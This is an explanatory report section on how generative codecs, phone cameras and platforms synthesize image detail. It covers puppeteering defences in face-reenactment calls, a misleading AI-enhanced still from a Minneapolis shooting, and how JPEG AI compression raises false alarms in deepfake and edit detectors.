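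The figure also leaves out the source picture, on the assumption that the sender transmits it once or reuses one from an earlier call. If the picture takes one bit per pixel, it adds about 33 kilobytes. The saving is then still tenfold over a ten-minute call, but only 3.4-fold over a ten-second one.

### Base pictures and face data

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Face Video Coding Techniques and Standardization Efforts*, date the idea of sending a description of a face instead of its pixels to at least the 1950s, long before neural networks made it practical. The MPEG-4 standard of the 1990s included a way to code faces as animation parameters, but the software of the time drew faces poorly and the feature was never widely used.

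The Joint Video Experts Team (JVET), through which ISO/IEC and ITU write video standards together, began work on a new standard in January 2023. By 2025 its members had submitted more than 60 proposals. *Standardizing Generative Face Video Compression using Supplemental Enhancement Information* (Chen, Ye et al., 2024) describes the scheme JVET chose, which leaves existing codecs unchanged. The sender compresses an occasional base picture with an ordinary codec and puts the face data into supplemental enhancement information (SEI) messages, optional data that a video stream can carry alongside its pictures. The receiver unpacks the base picture with an ordinary decoder, and a generator combines it with the face data.

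The messages have to serve many incompatible designs. Some codecs describe a face by keypoints, others by a small grid of numbers that people can't interpret. JVET found that coordinates and matrices cover all of them, and defined a message that can hold either. It also provides for a translator, a small network that converts one codec's face data into the form another codec's generator uses. In tests, a sender and a receiver with different codecs still scored better than VVC, the newest ordinary codec, on a perceptual measure.

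For authenticity, it matters more that the standard defines the format of the face data but not the generator, which can be any network that draws a face from such data. A sender may include a web identifier pointing to a generator specification, but the scheme sets no conformance requirements for the pictures a receiver produces, whereas JPEG AI fixes a small set of decoders. Two people on the same group call could therefore see differently drawn teeth, or a mouth that is closed in one version and slightly open in the other, even though both devices follow the standard. A device that doesn't support the messages shows only the base pictures. In JVET's main tests, the sender transmits one base picture per clip, so such a device would show a still portrait. The related text from ISO/IEC (2026) even allows receivers to ignore such messages or use them in a manner that differs somewhat from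 the specification.

The format also allows deliberate changes. In the standardization paper, Chen and colleagues list user-chosen animation and filters among the intended uses, along with a cartoon face that protects privacy while moving with the speaker. One proposed addition changes where the pupils point.

### How much it saves, and by what measure

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Models at the Frontier of Compression*, tested five face codecs against VVC under JVET's test conditions. They trained all five on the same 10,000 videos and measured how many fewer bits each needed than VVC for the same score on DISTS and LPIPS, which compare pictures by features that an image-recognition network extracts.

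| Codec | Numbers per frame | Bits saved against VVC, 256 × 256 pixels (DISTS) | Bits saved, 512 × 512 (DISTS) | Bits saved, 512 × 512 (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 20 | 67% | 71% | 66% |
| CFTE | 16 | 56% | 64% | 47% |
| FV2V (NVIDIA's design with 15 keypoints) | 57 | 52% | 66% | 53% |
| FOMM | 60 | 45% | 39% | 12% |
| TPS | 100 | 15% | 41% | 29% |

At about 5 kilobits per second, faces encoded with VVC were almost unrecognizable, while most of the generative codecs still produced clear ones. Nokia, whose engineers helped write the VVC standard, cites "a few kilobits per second" in *Upgrading H.26x video coding features for the AI era*.

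The generative codecs fell far behind VVC on the older measures, which compare pixels directly, and giving them more bits soon stopped improving their scores. Chen and colleagues explain in the 2025 survey that designers optimize these codecs for how the result looks and don't guarantee that its pixels line up with the original's. The conflict between realism and accuracy described in the previous section is severe at these bitrates.

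The choice of score therefore decides which codec ranks higher, and the survey compared the scores with human ratings to find which to trust. Twenty people rated 1,056 clips from eight generative codecs. After the researchers removed inconsistent ratings, DISTS correlated with the human scores at 0.86 and LPIPS at 0.85, compared with 0.52 for PSNR, the standard pixel measure. These results support using perceptual scores to rank generative codecs against each other. They don't directly support the savings in the table, because none of the rated clips came from VVC. People also disliked some clips that scored well on DISTS and LPIPS. Many of these came from RDAC, a codec that sends corrections at intervals, and the researchers suspect that flicker from the corrections annoyed people.

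RDAC builds on DAC but sends some of what the camera recorded after the opening picture, and its results suggest how much that reduces the saving. Compared with VVC, it saved 26 per cent on DISTS but only 6 per cent on LPIPS. MRDAC, which sends several base pictures instead of one, saved 28 and 29 per cent respectively. The tests of both covered a somewhat higher range of quality than those of the codecs in the table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a good part of the saving comes from sending almost nothing after the opening picture.

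The base picture can take up most of the data in a call. In the standardization paper, Chen and colleagues found that when FV2V compressed clips of 512 by 512 pixels, the single base picture took up 73 per cent of the bits at the best quality setting and 12 per cent at the worst.

The remaining errors tend to fall on the parts of the face that people watch most closely. Chen and colleagues report in the same paper that FV2V sometimes gets the mouth region wrong and CFTE sometimes gets the eyes wrong. Someone who later tried to settle a disputed word by lip-reading a recording of such a call would be relying on mouth movements that the generator synthesized.

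### From approval to use

The standard was complete by mid-2026. MPEG (2025) promoted the fourth edition of the SEI standard to final draft in October 2025, and the January 2026 edition of ITU's *Versatile supplemental enhancement information messages for coded video bitstreams* (2026) has a clause on generative face video. Three video codecs then adopted the messages. ITU approved the fourth edition of VVC, *Versatile video coding* (2026), and a revision of the older H.265, *High efficiency video coding* (2026), on 13 January. H.264, *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services* (2026), followed on 13 June. H.264 matters most for reach because so many devices can already decode it, and the face data can now travel inside its streams.

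Approval gives software makers a common format, but they still have to supply a generator that runs fast enough. The standardization paper timed the decoders on a powerful data-centre graphics processor. At 512 by 512 pixels, the generative decoders produced between 8 and 15 frames per second, too few for a smooth call, while VVC's decoder reached 157. At 256 by 256 pixels, a slimmed-down version of CFTE reached 27. Research groups have shown faster systems, including one from 2021 that ran in real time on a phone's processor, but the 2025 survey still listed computing demands on phones as an unsolved problem and treated practical deployment as a future step.

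In October 2020, NVIDIA announced Maxine, a toolkit for companies that build video-call services, and promised video at about a tenth of the bandwidth that H.264 needs. Maxine also offers noise removal, upscaling and gaze correction, so a service that uses it does not necessarily reenact faces. Whether a particular call uses reenactment depends on the software at both ends, and viewers cannot reliably tell from the picture.

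### Driving someone else's face

The codec does not require the source picture to show the person in front of the camera. Wang and colleagues point out that the source could be a photograph from a different day, a picture of a different person or even a painted portrait. With consent, this is useful, as with the cartoon face. In puppeteering, one person's movements animate the face of another person who has not agreed to it. The others on the call believe they are talking to the person they see, and because it happens live, the impostor can answer their questions.

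A codec that reproduces a caller's face well can also be good at animating one person's picture with another person's movements. Wang and colleagues tested this use and scored how well the output kept the identity of the person in the picture, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On their new collection of videos, their system scored 0.78 and two earlier ones scored 0.70 and 0.54. Keeping that identity intact serves impostors as well as honest users of avatars.

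To identify an impostor in a reenactment call, it is more useful to check whether the movements belong to the person whose face is on the screen than to run a deepfake detector. A network generates an honest caller's picture too, so a perfect detector would flag every call.

### Checking who is driving

Two research groups have tried to answer this question, using different evidence. *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* (2023), by Ekta Prashnani, Koki Nagano and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses the finished video. The method relies on people's characteristic ways of moving their faces when they speak. A network converts the facial motion in a clip into a list of numbers, called a fingerprint. During training, it learns to give similar fingerprints to clips driven by the same person, whichever face appears in them, and different fingerprints to clips with different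 drivers. To check a call, the software compares its fingerprint with one from footage known to show the real person.

No suitable data existed, so the researchers recorded people giving short scripted and improvised monologues, then rendered one person's movements with another person's face to make synthetic videos in which they knew both identities. Their results show that motion can be used to tell drivers apart in such videos. They are weaker evidence about a real call, where someone may be tired, reading from a script or trying to imitate the victim's manner.

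Danial Samadi Vahdati, Tai Duc Nguyen and Matthew Stamm of Drexel University examined the transmitted data in *Defending Low-Bandwidth Talking Head Videoconferencing Systems From Real-Time Puppeteering Attacks* (2023). They found that the pose and expression numbers, which come from the driver's face, contain traces of the driver's identity. Their defence runs on the receiver's side, takes little computation and needs no change to the way the call is transmitted.

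NVIDIA's system helps explain why identifying the driver of a puppeteered call is possible but hard. Its designers meant to keep a face's identity in the neutral keypoints and only movement in the transmitted offsets. The neutral keypoints come from the source picture, so in a puppeteered call they describe the victim. They also identify people only weakly. When Wang and colleagues used them to pick the right person out of 384, they were right 7 per cent of the time, against 0.26 per cent for guessing. A defence therefore has to identify the driver from the offsets, which is possible because the separation of identity from movement is imperfect. If codec designers get better at removing identity from the motion data, which would also make avatars look better, the driver will be harder to identify.

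Vahdati, Nguyen and Stamm later joined the NVIDIA researchers for *Unmasking Puppeteers* (2025), where they call the effect biometric leakage. Their network learns to remove pose and expression from the transmitted numbers and keep what stays constant about the driver. A similarity test on the result then raises an alarm if the driver doesn't match the face on the screen, without analysing the video itself. In their experiments with several face generators, the method outperformed earlier puppeteering defences, ran in real time, and worked on material unlike its training data.

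Such a check needs access to the face data, which a call service has but a person with a saved recording usually does not. It also needs a threshold for flagging calls. Puppeteered calls are presumably rare, so suppose that one call in 10,000 is puppeteered, and that the check catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest calls. In a million calls, it would catch 95 impostors and flag 9,999 honest callers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right. An alarm that unreliable could justify calling the person back on a known number, but not cutting off the call or accusing anyone.

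An impostor may also control the sending software and could alter the motion data to hide the traces that a defence relies on. The 2026 SEI standard has clauses on generative face video and digitally signed content, but a device's signature would be just as valid if somebody else sat in front of its camera.

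## Where do cameras and platforms already synthesize pixels?

By mid-2026, face-reenactment codecs had a finished standard but little confirmed use. Google, by contrast, had no standard to follow when it announced a phone in August 2025 whose camera software includes a generative model. It extended the feature in its next phone a year later. A picture can therefore contain synthesized detail before anyone compresses, sends or edits it.

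### Inside the phone camera

A camera processor, the software and hardware that turn sensor readings into a saved picture, has long done more than copy those readings. In the dark, for instance, a phone averages a burst of short exposures. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging sixteen frames cuts it to a quarter. The average still consists of light that reached the sensor, though at slightly different moments.

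Learned processing adds an estimate, in which a network trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures predicts what a cleaner version of the new picture would look like. A finished night photograph can mix both methods, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Boone and Rathi (2026) announce in *The Pixel 11 series* that Night Sight, Google's night mode, now captures up to four and a half times faster at the same quality. They credit an upgraded camera processor, redesigned software and better sensors. The telephoto sensor is 30 per cent more sensitive to light than its predecessor. If all the saved time were exposure time, that camera would collect 1.3 ÷ 4.5, or about 29 per cent, as much light as before, and software would have to make up the difference. Some of the saving may come from elsewhere, and Google gives no breakdown.

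Long zoom is the clearer case because Google describes it as generative. The Pixel 10 Pro has a 5x lens in front of a 48-megapixel sensor, and the phone has to crop to zoom further. At 30x, the crop covers about 1.3 million sensor pixels. At 100x, it covers a twentieth of the sensor's width and height, or 120,000 pixels. A 12-megapixel picture saved from that crop would have 100 pixels for each one recorded.

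Up to about 30x zoom, the Pixel 10 Pro uses an older method that uses machine learning to combine several frames and cameras. Beyond that, a feature called Pro Zoom (Pro Res Zoom at launch) passes the crop to a diffusion model, which runs on the phone in a single step instead of the usual many. According to *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, the model took about a minute to run when development began, and Google's engineers cut that to four or five seconds. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the process extrapolates "details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture", and the product page, *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom*, promises "new, detail-rich pixels".

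Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) calls the phone's 100x zoom a significant shift from earlier computational photography. The early results included the kind of error that a generative decoder makes. In one sample Android Authority examined, a passenger jet had very thin wings and an engine attached to neither. For Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*, a reviewer photographed the moon with the phone and with a smart telescope, and found that many of the phone's craters looked convincing but were not entirely accurate. He could check because the moon looks the same to everyone on a given night, but few people could run that test on a distant car or shop sign.

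Google built in three safeguards. The phone saves the original alongside the zoomed version, it attaches Content Credentials to its photos, and when it detects a person, it applies the diffusion model only to their surroundings and processes the person in the ordinary way. In August 2026 Google raised the limit to 120x on the Pixel 11 Pro, which would leave about 83,000 sensor pixels if the lens magnification and sensor resolution are unchanged. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the exception for people still applied. The exception protects faces, but other details in a photograph can also matter as evidence. Google's own demonstration pictures include a faraway truck, and the model could sharpen a truck's number plate into the wrong digits, just as a codec turned an 8 into a 6.

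Other features combine recorded pixels into a scene that no one could have seen. According to Google, Add Me blends two shots so that the photographer can appear in a group picture, and another feature merges the best expressions from a burst into one photograph. Each face in these pictures may still be a faithful recording. Phones can also upscale video. According to Engadget's *Google's Pixel 10 'Camera Coach' uses AI*, the Pixel 10 Pro offers 8K video only through Video Boost, which upscales 4K footage. An 8K frame has four times as many pixels as a 4K one, so software has to estimate three out of every four.

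Phone owners choose to zoom to 100x or merge a group shot, but they do not always choose how their photos are processed. Koskie (2025) notes in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* that new iPhones in 2018 automatically smoothed users' skin. Apple later called this a bug and reversed it.

### JPEG AI has a standard but not yet a product

Pro Zoom affects only pictures taken at extreme range, but a neural codec in everyday use would affect every picture that people save or share. JPEG AI is the first such codec to become an international standard. The JPEG committee, which developed it with ISO, IEC and ITU, started the project in January 2019 and later compared twelve submitted codecs. ISO published the core specification, *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025), that September. JPEG (2025) reported the approval of three more parts in October,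 covering profiles, reference software and the file format.

The phone version is a prototype. In their December tutorial *JPEG AI*, Ascenso, Alshina and Karabutov (2025) present what they call the first smartphone implementation of the decoder. It ran on a Huawei Mate50 Pro without a dedicated chip and, according to the committee, decoded 4K pictures in real time. All three presenters hold leading posts in the project and two work for Huawei, so the demonstration is good evidence that a phone can run the codec, but not that phone makers plan to use it.

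The tutorial also gives the computing cost of the three decoders, and the bits each one saves compared with VVC in its still-picture mode.

| Decoder | Intended hardware | Multiply-and-add operations per pixel | Bits saved against VVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary processor | 8,000 | 12% |
| Base | A phone's neural-network chip | 23,000 | 17% |
| High | Graphics processor | 214,000 | 24% |

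Optional coding tools add three or four percentage points to each saving. The committee advertises savings of about 30 per cent at equal quality as judged by viewers. The tutorial's figures are not directly comparable because they average seven automatic quality measures, but a phone would get less than the advertised saving because it would use one of the lighter decoders. Even with that decoder, a twelve-megapixel photograph needs about 276 billion operations.

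Encoding is slower, and the steps of the prototype encoder add up to about 1.3 seconds per picture on the same Huawei phone. More than a third of the time on the neural-network chip went on loading data rather than running the networks. The official reference software is slower still on an ordinary processor. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) timed it on face pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, using one processor thread, and measured 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to decode and 2.7 to 9.3 seconds to encode. The benchmark concludes that JPEG AI belongs on servers for now. Reference software is meant to define correct output, not to run fast, so these times reflect the current tools more than the codec's limits.

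Repeated compression is a further obstacle because a shared picture may pass through several services that each re-encode it. Ascenso and colleagues encoded and decoded two test pictures ten times in a row with the simple decoder at 0.75 bits per pixel. The pictures lost 14 and 15 decibels on the standard pixel measure of quality, and a 15-decibel loss means about 32 times as much squared error. The project team then retrained the encoder on its own output to limit the damage, which somewhat reduced performance for small files.

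In early 2026, the JPEG committee still listed mobile-ready encoders and decoders as a plan (JPEG, 2026). By July, according to Pinheiro's *112th JPEG Meeting in Leiria, Portugal*, its members were measuring energy use on different chips and working to make every device produce exactly the same output. They had converted part of the encoder to the whole-number arithmetic that this requires. Meanwhile, Google's Chrome browser adopted a different format, JPEG XL, a conventional codec that can repack existing JPEG files without loss (Chrome for Developers, *Shipping JPEG XL in Chrome*).

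JPEG AI's developers trained it for fidelity, so its widespread use would not by itself fill the web with generated detail. Its planned extensions could come closer to doing that. The project's framework includes a separate decoder route for image processing, and Ascenso and colleagues list super-resolution, denoising, low-light enhancement and inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture) among its tasks. This processing would work directly on the compressed file, so a receiver could output an enhanced picture without producing the plain one. The first version of the standard leaves these tasks to a second version.

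### YouTube Shorts in 2025

Viewers and creators noticed YouTube's processing before the company said anything about it. Over several months in 2025, people complained that some Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, looked artificial. Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025) collects several of these complaints. One Reddit user found the clips "smeary", as if they had an oil-paint effect. The YouTuber Rhett Shull thought that one of his own Shorts looked like a deepfake. Another creator, TheMrBravoShow, films on a 1980s camcorder to give his videos a nostalgic look, and he complained that heavy processing had removed it. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* reports that the musician Rick Beato noticed that a clip of his interview with the Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready seemed to have gone through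 a filter.

YouTube confirmed the processing after the technology channel TechLinked took up Shull's complaint. Its support account called it an "experiment to improve video quality with traditional machine learning". Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to creators, said the company used machine learning to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity" when processing uploads. He denied that this was generative AI and compared it to what smartphones do with photos and videos. YouTube had not told the creators, and they could not turn the processing off. On 26 August Ritchie wrote that YouTube was working on an opt-out.

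The technical distinction is real, since a restoration network can remove damage without any generative training, as the retrained JPEG AI codec did. Such networks tend to smooth away fine texture, and if the software then sharpens the edges, the result can look like paint. Viewers' descriptions fit YouTube's account, but a generative model could produce a similar look, and YouTube published no details that would show which kind of model it used.

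But the distinction does not answer the creators' complaint. Deblurring replaces recorded pixels with estimated ones whatever it is called, and denoising removes camcorder grain even when the creator chose the camcorder for that grain. Ritchie's comparison with phones also overlooks when the processing happens. As TechRadar points out, a phone finishes processing a picture before its owner sees it, so anyone who posts it has at least approved the result. YouTube changed videos after their creators had approved them. Viewers knew even less than the creators, and some reasonably concluded that the creators were posting AI-generated clips.

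Soon afterwards, in October 2025, YouTube announced Super Resolution, which automatically upscales videos uploaded below 1080p. This time it told creators in advance that they could opt out, that it would keep their original files, and that viewers could still select the original resolution. These terms would have addressed most of the complaints about Shorts.

TikTok did this before YouTube. In 2021, according to Koskie, some Android users found that the app had applied a beauty filter to their posts without asking. He thinks YouTube probably acted within its legal rights, and he expects similar cases.

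Upscaling can also happen on the viewer's own computer. NVIDIA's RTX Video Super Resolution, released in 2023, sharpens and enlarges streamed video in Chrome and Edge on computers with a suitable graphics card. The uploader and the platform are not involved. Some video-call software, including NVIDIA's Maxine toolkit, also offers upscaling.

### An enhanced frame from Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun. Videos from several bystanders show him holding a phone before agents tackled him. News organizations that examined the footage reported that an agent then took Pretti's gun from its holster.

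The videos are blurry at the moment of the shooting, and a much sharper still soon circulated. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) traced it to a real frame that someone had enhanced with AI. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's Gemini adds to pictures it creates or edits. The general shapes match the footage, but many details do not:

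| In the genuine footage | In the enhanced still |
|---|---|
| Pretti holds a phone | An object in his right hand resembles a handgun |
| A kneeling agent | The agent has no head and no visible hands |
| The sole of a man's boot in the lower left corner | Something like a jagged rock or a block of ice |
| A paved road covered with dirt and snow | Granular asphalt |

The agent's leg also merges into a gun on the ground. A careful viewer catches errors like the missing head, which helped fact-checkers identify the image. The object in Pretti's hand was more dangerous because it looked plausible and bore directly on the disputed question. A small dark shape in a blurred hand could be a phone or a pistol, and a generator has to draw something sharp.

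The edited image misled people on opposite sides. Raymond Thomas, a retired US general, posted it without a caption in reply to statements by two Trump administration officials. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula. Durbin's office told AFP the next day that staff had not realized the picture had been "slightly edited", in a statement carried by Channels TV. The edit was not slight, since it removed a man's head and may have added a weapon, but the phrase shows how easily people mistake enhancement for cleaning up an image.

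AI tools also added false details to other pictures from the same weeks. A short video of Pretti's gun supposedly misfiring in an agent's hand was labeled "AI enhanced". Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, found that an AI tool had made it from real footage and added the muzzle flash, the smoke and the sparks on the pavement. After the earlier Minneapolis shooting of Renee Good, users asked the chatbot Grok to reveal a federal agent's face, and Briceño reports that it drew a completely different person. CP24 (2026) links AI-enhanced images from the two shootings to false accusations.

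Newsrooms handled the enhanced still better than they handled a portrait. Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* reports that no credible outlet published the still. But the cable channel MS NOW aired an AI-edited version of Pretti's staff portrait that made his shoulders look broader. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the channel had taken the picture from the internet without noticing the edit. Editors have much more reason to scrutinize a frame of a killing than a portrait.

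### Who applies the processing, and who knows

These cases differ more in where the processing happens between camera and viewer than in the neural networks they use. That location largely determines who could know about the change and whether an unaltered version remains.

| Who applies it | Example | Who knows | Does the original survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing device | Pro Zoom on a Pixel phone | The photographer chose the zoom; the label in the file can inform others | Yes, the phone saves it beside the new version |
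| Capturing device | Night modes and burst merging | The photographer at most knows the mode is on | Usually only the merged picture |
| Sender's and receiver's software together | Face-reenactment codec in a call | Possibly neither caller | Only if the sender's device records its own camera |
| Platform | YouTube's 2025 processing of Shorts | Neither uploader nor viewers, until YouTube confirmed it | Yes, if the uploader kept the file; viewers do not get it |
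| Receiver | Upscaling in a browser | The viewer, if they know the setting is on | Yes, the incoming stream is unchanged |
| Later user | The enhanced Minneapolis still | The person who made it | Yes, but separately from the copies |

A bystander in a night photograph, a guest in a YouTube interview and a man in a stranger's video have no control over these steps and are not told about them. Of the measures described here, only Google's exception for people protects them directly.

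A surviving original also helps only people who can get access to it. Fact-checkers could compare the Minneapolis still with the footage because several people had filmed the scene and news organizations had verified their videos. If the only footage had been a blurry clip on one phone, most people might have seen only the sharp still. The report later discusses whether software can recover the unaltered image from an AI camera's output.

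The steps can also build on one another. Suppose a bystander films an arrest from across a river. The phone upscales the clip, the platform denoises it, a viewer's browser enlarges it, and the viewer takes a screenshot and asks a chatbot to make it clearer. Each network processes the previous network's output as if it were a recording and cannot separate measured detail from estimated detail. The screenshot is a new file that contains none of the earlier versions. To find out what the sensor recorded, an investigator would have to trace the clip back to the bystander's phone, and might find only the upscaled copy there.

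## What happens to image and video deepfake detectors?

An investigator who cannot trace a clip to the phone that filmed it may use a deepfake detector, which needs only the file. But neural codecs leave much the same marks on real photographs as image generators leave on synthetic ones, so detectors often flag the compressed photographs as fake.

### What detectors look for

Some traces are visible, such as a hand with too many fingers or a reflection with the wrong perspective. Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026), in *Chroma Clues*, expect these to disappear because developers train generators to produce images that look right. Their detector uses colour instead, because generators tend to get the fine relationships between colours slightly wrong. This happens because many developers train them with LPIPS, the perceptual measure also used to rank face codecs, which penalizes errors in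 brightness much more than errors in colour.

Other traces come from the way a network builds a picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, first produces a small grid of numbers, which the upsampling layers of a decoder then enlarge in stages to a full-size picture. Suppose one row of the grid holds the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The simplest way to double its length is to repeat each value, which gives 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40. Neighbouring values now differ by 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, whereas a sensor recording the same smooth slope would give differences of about 5. Later layers add detail and blur this alternation, but a faint, regular pattern usually remains across the whole picture.

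Analysts make the rhythm visible by removing a picture's main content and measuring how strongly each repeating pattern occurs in the leftover noise. Averaged over many pictures from a generator, these measurements show a regular grid of bright points that photographs lack.

JPEG AI also decodes a small grid of numbers into a picture, and its upsampling layers leave a similar grid pattern in the picture. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) found bright points in the averages of 10,000 face photographs and 13,500 other pictures they had compressed with JPEG AI. The points were weaker than those of image generators, and their position and strength changed with the bitrate. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* shows such grid patterns for JPEG AI and for two image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL.

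Ordinary JPEG, by contrast, discards fine patterns, and *CO-SPY* (2025) found that this greatly reduces the differences detectors rely on to tell real images from synthetic ones.

### Nine detectors and JPEG AI

Cannas and colleagues measured how much these traces matter. They took genuine pictures from seven standard collections, including faces, everyday scenes and uncompressed camera photographs, and paired them with fakes of similar content from 20 generation methods. They ran seven detector designs, two of them in two versions, on the pictures before and after JPEG AI compression at six bitrates from 0.12 to 2 bits per pixel.

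Several choices make the comparison fair to the detectors. The researchers tested nearly every detector only on datasets its own designers had used, and they left out any dataset on which a detector did poorly before compression. They also used JPEG AI's best decoder and kept the threshold the same throughout.

The table gives the share of genuine pictures that each detector flagged as fake. Three of the detectors build on CLIP, a general-purpose network trained to match pictures with captions.

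| Detector | Before JPEG AI | 0.12 bits per pixel | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GAN pictures, a few of them blurred or JPEG-compressed | 4% | 56% | 35% | 16% | 6% |
| The same, with many blurred or JPEG-compressed pictures | 1% | 16% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Trained on GAN pictures, keeps more fine detail | 3% | 96% | 86% | 38% | 8% |
| The same design, trained on diffusion pictures | 0% | 97% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
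| CLIP features, trained on GAN pictures | 2% | 42% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| CLIP features, trained on diffusion pictures | 29% | 71% | 66% | 64% | 54% |
| The same, with compressed and resized pictures | 30% | 72% | 65% | 61% | 51% |
| NPR, which looks for upsampling traces between neighbouring pixels | 13% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Trained on faces, scores a picture patch by patch | 16% | 96% | 78% | 61% | 32% |
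| Average of the nine | 11% | 72% | 56% | 39% | 28% |

At 0.12 bits per pixel, a twelve-megapixel photograph takes up about 180 kilobytes, and the nine detectors flag an average of 72 per cent of genuine pictures. They flag fewer as files grow, and at one bit per pixel (1.5 megabytes) four of the nine are nearly back to normal, but people use neural codecs mainly to make files small.

Poor picture quality does not explain why the detectors flagged JPEG AI pictures. At half a bit per pixel, the pictures scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the originals on MS-SSIM, one of the JPEG committee's own measures, yet the detectors flagged 39 per cent of them on average.

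The detector with the fewest false alarms was trained on many damaged pictures. It also missed about half of the fakes even before compression, so part of its tolerance is a general tendency to label pictures genuine. The third detector in the table failed in the opposite way. At 0.12 bits per pixel, it flagged 96 per cent of the fakes and 96 per cent of the genuine pictures, so a flag gave no information about whether a picture was fake.

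NPR is the clearest case because its designers built it to find upsampling traces. It labelled almost every picture compressed with JPEG AI as fake, real or not. When Cannas and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary JPEG at a quality setting of 65, NPR labelled every picture as genuine, including the fakes. Most of the other detectors also missed more fakes after JPEG compression, without raising more false alarms.

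### Locating edits

Cannas and colleagues also tested three leading tools (TruFor, MMFusion and IFOSN) that mark which part of a picture someone has altered, for example by pasting in an object from another photograph. They ran the tools on five standard collections of altered pictures and measured the results with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool finds most of the altered area and marks little else.

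| Tool | F1 before compression | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | JPEG AI, 1.0 | JPEG, quality 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| MMFusion | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| IFOSN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Strong JPEG AI compression halved or nearly halved the scores, as the tools missed parts of the real edit and marked untouched areas as altered. Ordinary JPEG at a fairly low quality setting lowered each tool's score by only 0.08. IFOSN was the most robust to light JPEG AI compression, possibly because its designers had trained it to withstand the processing that social networks apply to images.

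Tools that mark edited regions look for inconsistencies within a picture, such as noise that differs between a pasted object and its background. A neural decoder redraws every pixel, so it can hide real inconsistencies and create new ones where some areas are harder to reconstruct than others. A false mark on a genuine photograph can do more damage than a false overall score, because it suggests that someone changed a specific part of the picture.

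### Retraining

The detectors' training data contained no JPEG AI pictures, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Cannas and colleagues compressed 20 per cent of the face-trained detector's original training data with JPEG AI and retrained the detector. Its false positive rate fell from 96 to 65 per cent at 0.12 bits per pixel, from 61 to 25 per cent at 0.5, and from 32 to 16 per cent at 1.0, which equals its rate on uncompressed pictures. But it missed 19 per cent of the fakes among ordinary pictures, up from 15.

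So retraining removed most of the problem for larger files and about a third of it for the smallest. The researchers call the result preliminary and think training might need a much larger share of JPEG AI examples. Uhlenbrock and colleagues ran into the same limit in 2026. Their colour detector's training set included JPEG AI pictures at three strengths, but all three were still among the kinds of processing that hurt the detector most. This is a weak test of what retraining can do, because by their recipe only 24 of the 800 training pictures had been through JPEG AI.

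### Invented detail and detector errors

*Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) found that the codecs that invent the most detail did not cause detectors the most trouble. Lu and Ebrahimi trained two detectors of manipulated faces, Capsule-Forensics and XceptionNet, on uncompressed video frames. They then measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 per cent, and random guessing gives 50 per cent.

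Capsule-Forensics and XceptionNet both scored above 99 per cent on unaltered frames. After compression with bmshj, an early neural codec without a generative decoder, Capsule-Forensics scored between 51 and 55 per cent and XceptionNet about 50, at every quality setting. HiFiC, whose GAN decoder invents texture, lowered their scores less than bmshj or ordinary JPEG did, even at extremely low bitrates. Lu and Ebrahimi infer that HiFiC introduces fewer of the artifacts that disrupt other networks. This may be because a GAN decoder learns to imitate the statistics of real photographs, but they did not test this.

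The training data affected detector performance as much as the codec did. When Lu and Ebrahimi trained and tested the same two detectors on another dataset, Celeb-DFv2, the average AUC after bmshj compression was 95 per cent for Capsule-Forensics and 87 per cent for XceptionNet.

The study is a limited guide to false alarms because an AUC does not show whether a detector failed by flagging genuine faces or by passing fakes. The detectors also looked for swapped or altered faces, not fully synthetic pictures, and Cannas and colleagues did not test HiFiC. HiFiC changed a legible telephone-style number and removed people from the Paris steps, while JPEG AI's developers trained their codec for fidelity. A detector can pass a picture whose meaning has changed and flag one that is nearly faithful, so its score is not a reliable measure of how much detail a network invented.

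### JPEG traces as a sign of genuineness

Detectors make mistakes partly because of the images they are trained on. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six commonly used training datasets. In all six, the real images were JPEG-compressed because they came from the web, while the synthetic ones were PNG files, a lossless format. A detector trained on such data can score well by labeling images with JPEG artifacts as real.

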